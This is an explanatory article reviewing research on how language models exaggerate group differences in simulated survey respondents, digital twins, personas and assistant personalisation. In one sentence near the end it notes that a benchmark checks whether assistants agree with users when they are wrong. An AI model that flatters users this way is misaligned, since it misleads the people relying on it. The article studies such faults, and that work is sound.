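In all but the most male-dominated jobs, women made up a larger share of the workers the final model wrote about than of actual American workers. The model can't have been simply amplifying the examples used in the first stage, because those mostly mentioned men in these jobs. But its secretaries were still the most likely to be women, and its carpenters the least. Later training can therefore change how often a group appears without removing its association with particular jobs.

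### When models learn from their own text

Small distortions could add up if a model's output becomes training data. Suppose each model matches its training data perfectly but generates text at a temperature of 0.9, and the next model learns from that text. A 70% majority becomes 72% after one round and 81% after five. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained this way may show a "caricatured version" of its teacher's biases. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues found that mixing generated text into the training data harmed performance on tasks directly related to the biases.

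Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report the most detailed test in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then gave it the first 30 tokens of each biography and had it write the rest. They trained the model on these completed biographies, had it write a new set, and repeated the process for five rounds.

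After each round, Proskurina and colleagues had the model read real biographies it hadn't trained on and choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They then compared its accuracy for men and women within each profession. The typical gap rose from 13.2 percentage points before the first round to 19.4 after the fifth. When the model trained repeatedly on the human-written biographies instead, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points.

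At the start, for example, the model recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and by the end the gap had grown to 43 points. Because the only other option was "physician", the model was increasingly mistaking male nurses for physicians. This is over-determination, since the person's gender was outweighing the rest of the biography.

The trend wasn't uniform. The gap for interior designers narrowed from 30 points to 21. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The typical gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's overall accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72%, so the smaller gap isn't evidence of recovery. The experiment also used a very small model and fed it only partly or wholly generated biographies. Developers who filter generated text or mix it with human writing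 may see less amplification.

### What contrast adds

Even without contrast, models can exaggerate what is common in a group by favouring the likelier answer, whereas contrast exaggerates what is distinctive of the group. The table shows both effects on the share of women in two occupations. The last column compares each occupation with the other, using the stereotype formula of Bordalo and colleagues with θ = 1.

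| Real shares of women | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likelier answer | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 40% and 60% | 0% and 100% | 35% and 65% |
| 70% and 90% | 84% and 99% | 100% and 100% | 38% and 97% |

Contrast nearly triples the gap between the two occupations in both rows. Always giving the more likely answer makes the gap ten times as large in the first row, where the occupations have different majorities, but removes it in the second, where both are mostly women. It also removes all variety within each occupation. A model can therefore understate the differences within groups and between them at the same time.

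The film fan's viewing is 30% comedies, so a recommender that always chose the likelier option between comedy and everything else would never suggest a comedy. One that contrasted the fan with the average viewer would suggest too many. Favouring the likelier answer can turn "most cooks are women" into "all cooks are women" without any contrast, but it can't turn a minority taste like the fan's into a caricature.

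## Do simulated groups differ more than real ones?

Several teams have compared models' survey answers with real people's, and their results conflict. In some studies, simulated groups differ from each other several times as much as real groups do, and in others much less.

### Where models place the two American parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested models with the equation that Bordalo and colleagues derived for averages, in which the believed average for a group overshoots the true one by γ times the real difference between the groups. They took ten policy questions from the American National Election Survey, on which self-described Republicans and Democrats had given their own positions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. They then asked six language models, 20 times each, where the Republican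 Party and the Democratic Party stood. The survey had also asked its respondents where the parties stood, so the models' errors can be compared with people's.

On the health insurance scale, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. Republicans averaged 4.9 and Democrats 3.1, a gap of 1.8 points. People estimated the gap at 2.25 points, and GPT-3.5 estimated it at 4.6. Jeoung and colleagues calculate γ from the Republican estimate alone, subtracting the real Republican average and dividing the result by the real gap. People placed the Republicans at 5.13, so their γ is (5.13 − 4.9)/1.8, or 0.13. GPT-3.5 placed them at 6.9, which gives 1.11.

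The table shows the average γ for each model. The last column comes from a questionnaire about moral judgement. The team had answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats, but no human estimates of each party's views.

| Who made the estimate | Model released | Average γ, policy issues | Average γ, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 2023 | 1.66 | 0.45 |
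| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Survey respondents | | 0.44 | |

All six models exaggerated more than people did on the policy issues. But γ varied widely between issues, with a standard deviation larger than its average for people and for three of the models. One reason is that the calculation divides by the real gap, which can be tiny. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 0.27 points on women's rights, so people who placed the Republicans 0.9 points too high got a γ above 3. When women's rights and abortion are excluded, people's average γ is almost zero, GPT-4's is still 0.83, and Llama 2's drops to 0.14.

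Adding up the gaps over all ten issues gives a steadier comparison than looking at any one issue. People put the parties 1.4 times as far apart as their supporters really were, compared with 2.0 times for Llama 2 and 3.2 times for GPT-3.5.

A positive γ shows that a model exaggerates, but not that it does so by comparing the two groups. Each γ solves one equation with one unknown, so any overshoot away from the other party gives a positive value, whatever its cause. Another analysis in the paper comes closer to testing the mechanism. On the scale from liberal to conservative, the Republicans' most distinctive answer was also their most common one, and four models overshot the Republican average by at most 0.89 points. On defence spending, the most distinctive Republican answer was 6 but the most common was 4, and the overshoot reached 2.01 points. Bordalo and colleagues' model predicts this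 pattern, though two issues are too few to establish it.

GPT-4's average errors stayed almost the same at every temperature from 0 to 2, so a tendency to pick the more likely answer doesn't explain them. That tendency accounts for much of the amplification in image labelling.

### When models answer as group members

Jeoung and colleagues had models describe the parties from outside, while a July 2026 study by Chen and colleagues had models answer as individual members of a population. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of attitudes in the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. For each question, they took about 100 real respondents and gave the model each person's demographic profile. The American profiles included political views and party as well as age, sex, race, education and region.

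One prompt was for the single answer the person would give, and another was for the probability of each possible answer. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B (both 2024), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026).

Chen and colleagues compared language models with other methods of predicting one person's answers from a demographic profile. A lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics, got 58.9% of the American answers right. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, got 62.2%, and the best language model only tied with the table. On the World Values Survey, the table got about 39% right and the language models got between 17% and 28%.

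The paper's measure of over-determination is the stereotyping index:

stereotyping index = η² among simulated people − η² among real people.

An index of +0.10 means that group membership explains ten percentage points more of the variation in the simulation than it does in reality. The median index was positive for every model and prompt, mostly between +0.03 and +0.14. (One combination is unusable because Llama 3.1 8B gave invalid answers 85% of the time.)

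The jump from about 1.5% to as much as 67% for politics and confidence in banks is therefore an extreme case. Attitudes to gender roles are another, with politics explaining about 10% among real people and 60% to 69% in the models. The American index also covers only three of the ten questions, because η² only works for answers with a natural order. On a measure that also works for unordered answers, the median association with demographics was still too strong for both Claude models. For Sonnet 4.6, the excess was statistically significant in 22 of 40 combinations of question and group.

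Chen and colleagues also examined how using simulated people would affect a team's choice of which segment of a population to target. Depending on the model, the median gap between the highest and lowest segments was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real one in the American survey and 2.0 to 4.7 times in the World Values Survey. A team using single answers from Sonnet 4.6 would pick the wrong segment in 50% of cases in the American survey and 72% in the World Values Survey.

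Some of the simulated splits barely exist among real people. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while simulated people differed by 74 points. In up to 41% of the international cases, a model showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less.

Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5, with a higher index on both surveys and with both prompts. Asking for probabilities instead of one answer brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the real one, but the index stayed positive. A simulated poll can therefore get the national percentages about right and still be wrong about who holds which view.

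However, part of the typical inflation may be noise. The human gaps come from the full surveys, while the simulated ones come from about 100 profiles per question. If 100 people fall evenly into seven political categories, each category has about 14. Even if everyone had the same 50% chance of giving the high answer, the highest and lowest category shares would be about 36 points apart by chance. Politics would also appear to explain about 6% of the variation, which is as large as many of the median index values.

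The same luck could make a team pick the wrong segment from a small sample of real people. A fairer comparison would be with the gaps among 100 real respondents drawn in the same way. Luck can't plausibly explain the 67% for banks or the 74-point split by education, so some of the exaggeration is real. But the medians probably overstate it.

### Too far apart and too much alike

Many researchers describe the main fault of simulated respondents as "flattening", but they use the word in two ways. According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models flatten the diversity within a group. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) use the word for differences between groups that shrink towards zero. Only this second kind of flattening would contradict Chen and colleagues. *Latent-Predisposition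 Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists "flatten or caricature groups" as a single consistent finding.

The evidence for too little variety is strong. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had a model adopt the profiles of real survey respondents and rate social and political groups from 0 to 100 (described in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, 2026). *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reports that the model's averages came close to the survey's, but its answers varied less, and some links between respondents' characteristics and their answers reversed.

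Newer models show the same lack of variety. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models from 2025 and 2026 classic tests of judgement. In one test, people bet repeatedly on a random outcome, and the best strategy is to back the more likely option every time. About 30% of real people do this, but all the models chose this strategy.

AI models can understate how much individuals vary without exaggerating the differences between groups. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 detailed profiles of 500 American adults and had it answer ten questions about distrust of the health care system as each of them. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation of the twins' answers averaged 0.60, compared with 1.14 among 400 jurors in Philadelphia. Neither the twins' answers nor the jurors'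 differed significantly by age, gender or education.

GPT-4 probably didn't introduce large divisions between groups here. The twins' answers varied only about half as much as the jurors', so a gap of any given size would have been easier to detect among the twins. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because two non-significant results don't show that two gaps are equal, and the jurors weren't the people the twins represented.

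Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to simulate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before real people answered them, so the model could not have memorized the results. The variance of the simulated answers averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for the real ones.

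GPT-4.1 was nevertheless good at ranking the questions by how much they divided city residents from county residents (a rank correlation of .88, where 1 is a perfect match), and moderately good for race (.68) and employment (.57). It failed for ideology (.08), but liberals and conservatives differed so little on these local questions that even the rankings from two random halves of the real sample correlated only weakly (.35). A ranking can be right even if every gap is the wrong size, so these correlations can't show whether the model exaggerated the gaps.

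Inflated gaps and narrow spread can occur together. Suppose two groups rate a policy from 1 to 7:

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Standard deviation of all answers | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.8 and 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.51 | 2% |
| Simulated people | 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% |

The gap between groups is 2.5 times too large, but the answers as a whole vary less than half as much as they should. Researchers could therefore correctly report either that the model flattens opinion or that it produces caricatures, depending on whether they measure the overall spread or the gap.

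This can happen because a person's answer depends not only on the traits in the profile but also on things like upbringing, experience and mood. A model that gives every profile its typical answer ignores these other influences, so people with similar profiles answer alike. If the typical answer is the group's average, the spread within the group narrows but the gap between groups stays correct. If it is more extreme than the average, because the model picks the group's majority view or its most distinctive one, the gap grows as well. The jump for confidence in banks is so large that it probably required both a narrower spread and a wider gap.

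### Evidence that models make groups too similar

Wang and colleagues (November 2026) give the most direct evidence against exaggerated gaps between groups. They studied 1,000 respondents to a 2019 Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality and 1,513 American respondents to a 2023 survey on national identity. The models received up to 15 demographic facts about each person and eight of that person's answers to other questions.

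The team then selected every difference between two groups that was at least 5 points among real people and statistically reliable, about 1,270 in each survey. For each difference, they measured the gap inflation, which is below 1 when a model makes the groups too similar. The table shows each model's median.

| Model | Released | Economic inequality | National identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
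| Qwen3.5 27B | 2026 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 2026 | 0.64 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.53 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2026 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2025 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 2024 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
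| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Statistical model fitted to real answers | | 0.74 | 0.55 |

No language model's ratio reached 1 on either survey. Claude Haiku 5.5, also from 2026, had to state its own probabilities, so the size of its ratio can't be compared with the others, but it was also well below 1.

The shortfall was mostly in attitudes. The typical open model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. For example, White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a priority for the federal government, but seven of the eleven open models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible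 for providing an adequate income in retirement, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It widened the typical gap in Chen and colleagues' test but shrank it to about a quarter of its real size or less in Wang and colleagues'. The tests differ in at least three ways that matter.

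The most obvious difference between the studies is politics. Chen and colleagues' American profiles stated each person's political views and party, and their most extreme American results involve politics. Wang and colleagues' profiles left out both. Jeoung and colleagues' results are also about parties. A political label may push a model towards the positions that parties and activists argue for, while "Catholic" or "Black" gives it less information about how to answer a question on economic inequality.

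Each study also chose cases in a way that favours its conclusion. Chen and colleagues compared the highest and lowest of several small groups, which makes simulated gaps look large. Wang and colleagues kept only differences that were large among real people. Some of those differences were large partly by chance, so an accurate model would tend to score somewhat below 1.

Their statistical model, which was trained on other respondents' answers to the same question, reached only 0.74 and 0.55. By comparison, GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.64 is a modest shortfall, and Gemma 4 31B produced larger differences than the statistical model. The selection also excludes every question on which real groups agree, the kind of question on which Chen and colleagues found invented differences.

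Studies also differ in how they collect answers. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities a model assigned to every option. They note that drawing a single answer per respondent, as Pew did in its 2026 evaluation, can make an attitude that is common in a group look nearly unanimous. This may explain some of the gap inflation, but not all of the over-determination, because Chen and colleagues' index stayed positive when they asked for probabilities. Small changes in format also have large effects. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the Claude models' single answers in the American survey, compared with 1% to 3% between two runs of the same prompt.

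In both studies, larger models tied answers more closely to the group. Among Wang and colleagues' models, this brought gaps that were too small closer to reality. In every model family they tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced more of the real differences on economic inequality. Among Chen and colleagues' models, it strengthened an association that was already too strong.

So no single inflation factor applies to all simulated groups. A correction that suits questions about partisanship could erase the small differences a model shows between religious groups.

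### Is contrast the cause?

None of these studies trained a model to represent a group by its differences from others. The researchers put a description into a prompt, and whatever the model had learned about the group came from ordinary training. The results show that exaggeration occurs, but not whether contrast causes it.

Another possible explanation is that a model gives every profile the group's majority answer, which can widen gaps even if the model never compares groups. A model may also assume more than the prompt states. Zhang and Ma point out that "65 years old" can bring in retirement, poor health or a lower income, because those traits often appear together in text. Real 65-year-olds are also retired more often than younger people, so this would be harmless if the model got the proportions right. But if it treats every 65-year-old as retired and ill, the gap between young and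 old becomes too large.

The contrast may also come from the people who wrote the models' training text. Writers tend to mention that someone is a conservative when it matters to the story, just as caption writers mentioned a mechanic's gender more often when the mechanic was a woman. A model that reproduced such text faithfully would make simulated conservatives sound conservative on every subject.

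Some of the findings are hard to explain by contrast alone. If a model knew the true averages and exaggerated each group's difference from a common reference, the gaps would grow but the groups would stay in the same order. Contrast of that kind can't put atheists above Catholics when they are 34 points below in the survey, or make a team choose the wrong segment. Those errors require false beliefs about the groups, or noise. Contrast could still widen a gap that the model already has in the wrong direction.

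An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the reference group while keeping the target group the same, as Bordalo and colleagues did with the coloured T-shirts. A model could answer the same questions twice in the role of a Catholic, first after reading about a survey of Catholics and atheists, then after reading about one of Catholics and evangelical Protestants. Real Catholics' views don't depend on which group they are compared with. If the simulated Catholic's answers moved away from whichever comparison group the prompt mentioned, that would be evidence of contrast, and the size of the shift would show how much contrast contributes.

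## Does knowing more about an individual replace the group stereotype?

A model given only the fact that someone is a 50-year-old Catholic woman has little to use except its associations with such people. If it also had her answers to hundreds of questions, or a long interview with her, it could use those instead. Developers of digital twins depend on this idea, and researchers have tested it with several kinds of personal data.

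### What 500 answers add to a demographic profile

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 Americans, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The team made a digital twin of each person by putting those earlier answers in GPT-4.1's prompt. They then ran the same studies on the twins and compared the twins' responses with the people's on 164 outcomes.

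The team also tried the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information. The table gives the accuracy and correlation for each version. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance, as a share of the scale, between the model's answer and the person's. The correlation shows how well the model ranks people on a given outcome.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
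|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The model had a correlation above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

The full set of answers improved the correlation but didn't make the twins detectably more accurate than demographics alone. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. The demographic version might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. The full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order.

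Newer models didn't solve the problem. The team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

The paper identifies five distortions. Twins stayed too close to the model's default answers (insufficient individuation) and relied too much on demographics (stereotyping). They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics (representation bias). They also differed from their human counterparts in their attitudes (ideological bias), for instance by trusting other people more and being more accepting of hiring algorithms. Finally, they knew facts that the real people didn't and avoided some common errors of reasoning (hyper-rationality).

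### How a twin can be too generic and too stereotyped

A twin can stay too close to the model's default and also rely too heavily on demographics. It can start at the default, with demographics determining most of how far it moves from there.

Suppose a model answers 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 when it knows nothing about a person, and her real answer is 80. Given her demographics, the model answers 58. Given her 500 other answers as well, it answers 62. It has moved 12 of the 30 points toward her real answer, and 8 of those 12 came from her demographics. The final answer is 4 points from the one based on demographics alone and 18 points from her real one.

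Peng and colleagues found the same order. The twins' answers were closest to the demographic version's, at an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the default's at 0.175 and the real person's at 0.252. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

These distances are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they look. A person's answer depends partly on mood and chance, which no prompt can capture, so two sensible predictions will often be closer to each other than to the real answer. Even a statistical model that used the data perfectly would stay close to the demographic prediction if the 500 answers were barely relevant to the new question.

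Low variation isn't always a fault either. When predictions correlate only weakly with the truth, shrinking them toward the average makes them more accurate. If the correlation is 0.2 and the average prediction matches the average answer, the mean squared error is lowest when the predictions vary a fifth as much as people's answers. If the twins varied as much as people do, their squared error would be 60% higher than if they all gave the average answer. Until twins predict the differences between people much better, developers have to choose between the best guess about each person and a realistically varied population.

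Uncertainty can justify moving a prediction towards the average (shrinkage), but it doesn't justify giving demographics more weight than they have among real people (over-determination). The distances alone can't show whether the twins overweight demographics in this way.

### What long interviews improve

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported more encouraging results. An automated interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, asking about their life stories and views on society. The team put each person's full transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person.

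The interview-based simulations matched people's survey answers 69% of the time, while people matched their own answers 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Relative to people's own consistency, the simulations scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for simulations based on demographics and 0.70 for those based on a short paragraph each person had written about themselves. When the team deleted a random 80% of each interview, the score fell only to 0.79.

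In a 2026 revision, the team repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added a version that had both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. This raised accuracy on the survey from 60.4% with demographics alone to 72.8%. The revision also measured several distortions directly:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
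| Standard deviation of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Agreement with the person's own answers | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreement with a simulation that knows nothing about the person | 75% | 64% | |

The correlation between ideology and attitudes is a measure of over-determination, and its square is roughly the share of variation in attitudes that ideology explains. That share was 32% with demographics alone, 14% with interviews and survey answers, and 7% among real people. The richer data therefore removed most of the excess, but ideology still explained about twice as much as it does among real people.

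In the last two rows, the richer simulations agreed with the real person more often than with the model's default, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found. Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with one based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on the self-written paragraph agreed with this demographic version 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Those based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic version. A short self-description may therefore leave the stereotype mostly in place.

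The richer data didn't help predict how participants played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28.

The kind of data each team used may explain much of the disagreement between Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The other survey answers were also similar in kind to the ones the model had to predict. Peng and colleagues' twins had to apply old answers to new studies, often on unrelated subjects. The teams also used different models, so the data may not fully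 explain the disagreement. Three members of Park's team later co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and they declare this interest in the revision.

Training a model on personal data reduced distortion more than putting the data in a prompt. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5 27B, on participants' responses. Across eight measures of distortion, the typical reduction relative to the demographic simulations was 69%, compared with 53.5% for Claude with the interviews and survey answers in its prompt. When they trained the open model on responses paired only with demographics, the reduction was 28%, so much of the benefit came from the personal data.

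### When invented detail makes a simulation worse

Two-hour interviews are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to make up details of a person's life. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about a million invented Americans. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. The second level added facts such as income and occupation, and the third added personality, politics and leisure interests. For the most detailed personas, a language model wrote a free-form description.

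The team then had models vote as these people in American presidential elections. With Llama 3.1 70B, the simplest personas produced results closest to the real ones. The simulated electorate moved further left with each increase in invented detail, and with free-form descriptions the Democratic candidate won every state in 2024. The same shift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were probably in the model's training data.

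As the model added detail, the descriptions contained more positive words, such as "love", "proud" and "community", and little about hardship. More of the simulated people also preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*, although Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare with that result.

When every state elects the same candidate, the simulation has lost a real difference between states rather than exaggerated it. The extra detail seems to have made everyone more like the sort of person the model writes about by default.

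Yet invented life stories can also make simulations more accurate. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) used open requests such as "Tell me about yourself" to get life stories from base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Kang then selected stories to match the demographics of the target population. With a story in the prompt, the models reproduced the spread of opinions in Pew Research Center surveys better than earlier persona methods did, including for under-represented groups. Longer and more consistent stories also helped the models reproduce how American partisans misjudge each other.

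Kang argues that many reported failures come from asking an assistant to play a role, because its training suppresses the variety of real people. This explanation fits the cheerful personas in Li and colleagues' study. But Kang also changed how the stories were written and selected, so the choice of model may not account for all the improvement.

### When accurate detail makes a simulation worse

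Accurate details can also mislead a model, especially if the prompt overstates them. *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to simulate a social network of 500 Americans, with personas based on real answers to the American National Election Studies survey. If a respondent had rated a politician or an institution above 90 out of 100, the prompt said "You love" them. It also listed the respondent's party, their 2020 vote, and things they hated.

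With these full personas, almost nobody followed a member of the other party, even though the simulated feed favoured posts from the other side. On real Twitter, about 20% to 33% of follow links cross party lines. Michailidis and Santos removed the lists of loves and hates from the personas, then the statement of party identity, then the past vote. With the first two removed, significantly more links crossed party lines, and still more did once the vote was removed. Even the shortest personas still described people as liberal or conservative.

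Removing the same statements from the public profiles that other users saw made little difference, so the excess came from the model's instructions about its own character. Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model treats descriptions as orders. A real person who dislikes the other party may still follow a funny or well-informed member of it, but the model seems to apply "You hate" as a rule in every decision. These results are preliminary and come from one small model. The removals were also cumulative, so the results don't show what each statement does on its own.

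Better predictions about individuals don't guarantee accurate estimates of the differences between groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compared simulated and real differences between political parties. When the prompt contained a summary of the persona instead of only the person's party, the error was 23% larger with Qwen3.8 and 10% larger with Qwen3.5.

### Why the most faithful personas can be caricatures

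In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that follow a persona closely also produce a realistic population. They created 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and personality. Eight models then took a standard personality test as each persona. The prompt assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of every trait, and the team measured fidelity by how well the test scores followed the order of the assigned levels.

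The models with the highest fidelity also separated the high and low groups most sharply. The team measured the separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within them. Personality researchers usually call a d of 2 huge. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, had an average d above 6, and Qwen3 32B reached 13.7.

That comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because it comes from groups such as men and women, which aren't sorted by personality. Comparing the third of real people with the highest extraversion scores to the third with the lowest would give a d of about 4, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. By this standard, a d of 6 is a moderate exaggeration, while 13.7 is still extreme.

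Like a high η², a high d can come from a wide gap between the group averages, a narrow spread within each group, or both. The test uses a scale from 1 to 5, so the two averages can't be more than 4 points apart, and a d of 13.7 would require a within-group standard deviation below 0.3 points. Personas with the same assigned level must therefore have given very similar answers, whatever their other attributes.

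The fidelity score helps explain the result. It rewards a model for keeping people with a high level of a trait above those with a low level. The safest way to do that is to push the two groups far apart, and the score has no penalty for pushing them too far.

Lower fidelity didn't make the population more realistic, though. MiniMax-M2-Her, the model that followed its personas least closely, had a d of only 1.1, but most of its answers formed combinations unlike real people's. Extra training for role-play also made the population narrower. After such training on literary characters, Llama 3.1 8B chose the middle answer 84% of the time.

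The models didn't exaggerate every attribute. The personas' political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the models' answers to 131 moral dilemmas. In written self-introductions, the models mentioned gender 89% of the time but social class only 23%. Xiao and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, so newer systems may behave differently.

### What an assistant infers about a real user

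In these simulations, the prompt describes the person the model should play. An assistant instead has to work out who its user is from the conversation, and it may infer a group the user never mentioned.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied this in 14,000 conversations between simulated users and three small open models. The users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically linked to a group. The study then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find out which group the model associated with the user.

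After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, such as a liking for miso soup, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The models almost never named the inferred group when the user asked directly, but the inference could still affect what they wrote. When one of these users asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it described Korean street food and K-pop.

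The study didn't measure how common these interests are in each group, so it can't show whether such inferences were exaggerated.

The evidence is clearer when users have already said who they are. All three models sometimes gave more weight to a stereotype, such as the association of designing clothes with women, than to the identity the user had stated. In Llama, the probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the two conflicted. Gemma's replies also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by pushing the model's internal activity towards the stated identity. When the user hadn't stated one, pushing the model towards "no information" made some replies mention the stereotyped group more often.

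Larger and newer models may keep a stereotype without applying it to the user. In informal tests, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 readily produced stereotypes in fiction. They tended to make surgeons men and nurses women, and they gave a character named José an income of about $42,000 and one named Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed both earned $4,000 a month.

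The models could also infer a user's social class, but their answers mostly didn't reflect it. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating their apartment. Gemini estimated that the first earned at least $800,000 a year and the second about $85,000. But when they asked what salary to request, it suggested $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second.

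Stereotypes had more influence on questions of taste. A cheerful book request with an emoji was more likely to get romance, and a blunt one was more likely to get science fiction. The writing style may have affected the choice directly, without any guess about gender. Still, the tests suggest that training can limit where a model applies a stereotype without removing it. There were too few tests to show how often this happens in ordinary use.

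### Exaggerating what users say about themselves

An assistant can also turn someone into a caricature without using a group stereotype. Suppose a 70-year-old user once said they enjoy comedy. Recommending war documentaries because of the user's age would be group stereotyping, while recommending a comedy every time would exaggerate the user's own stated taste. More information about the user can correct the stereotype by showing what this particular 70-year-old watches, but it can also make exaggeration more likely because it gives the assistant more facts to overuse.

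*OP-Bench* tests for this second mistake with 1,700 questions based on long conversations with 20 users. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's stored tastes, and others only seem related to them. The benchmark also checks whether an assistant gives nearly the same reply to different questions, and whether it agrees with users when they are wrong. It compares each model's results with and without a memory system.

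Memory lowered the score in every case, by between 26.2% and 61.1%. The loss was especially large for questions unrelated to the user's tastes. On these, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple search of past conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that organises and summarises what it stores. The near-perfect score without memory is expected, because the model has no stored tastes to misuse. The lower scores with memory reflect how often the systems brought up irrelevant personal facts.

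Part of the cause is that the models gave the memories they retrieved, relevant or not, more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question. ("Attention" here is a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input.)

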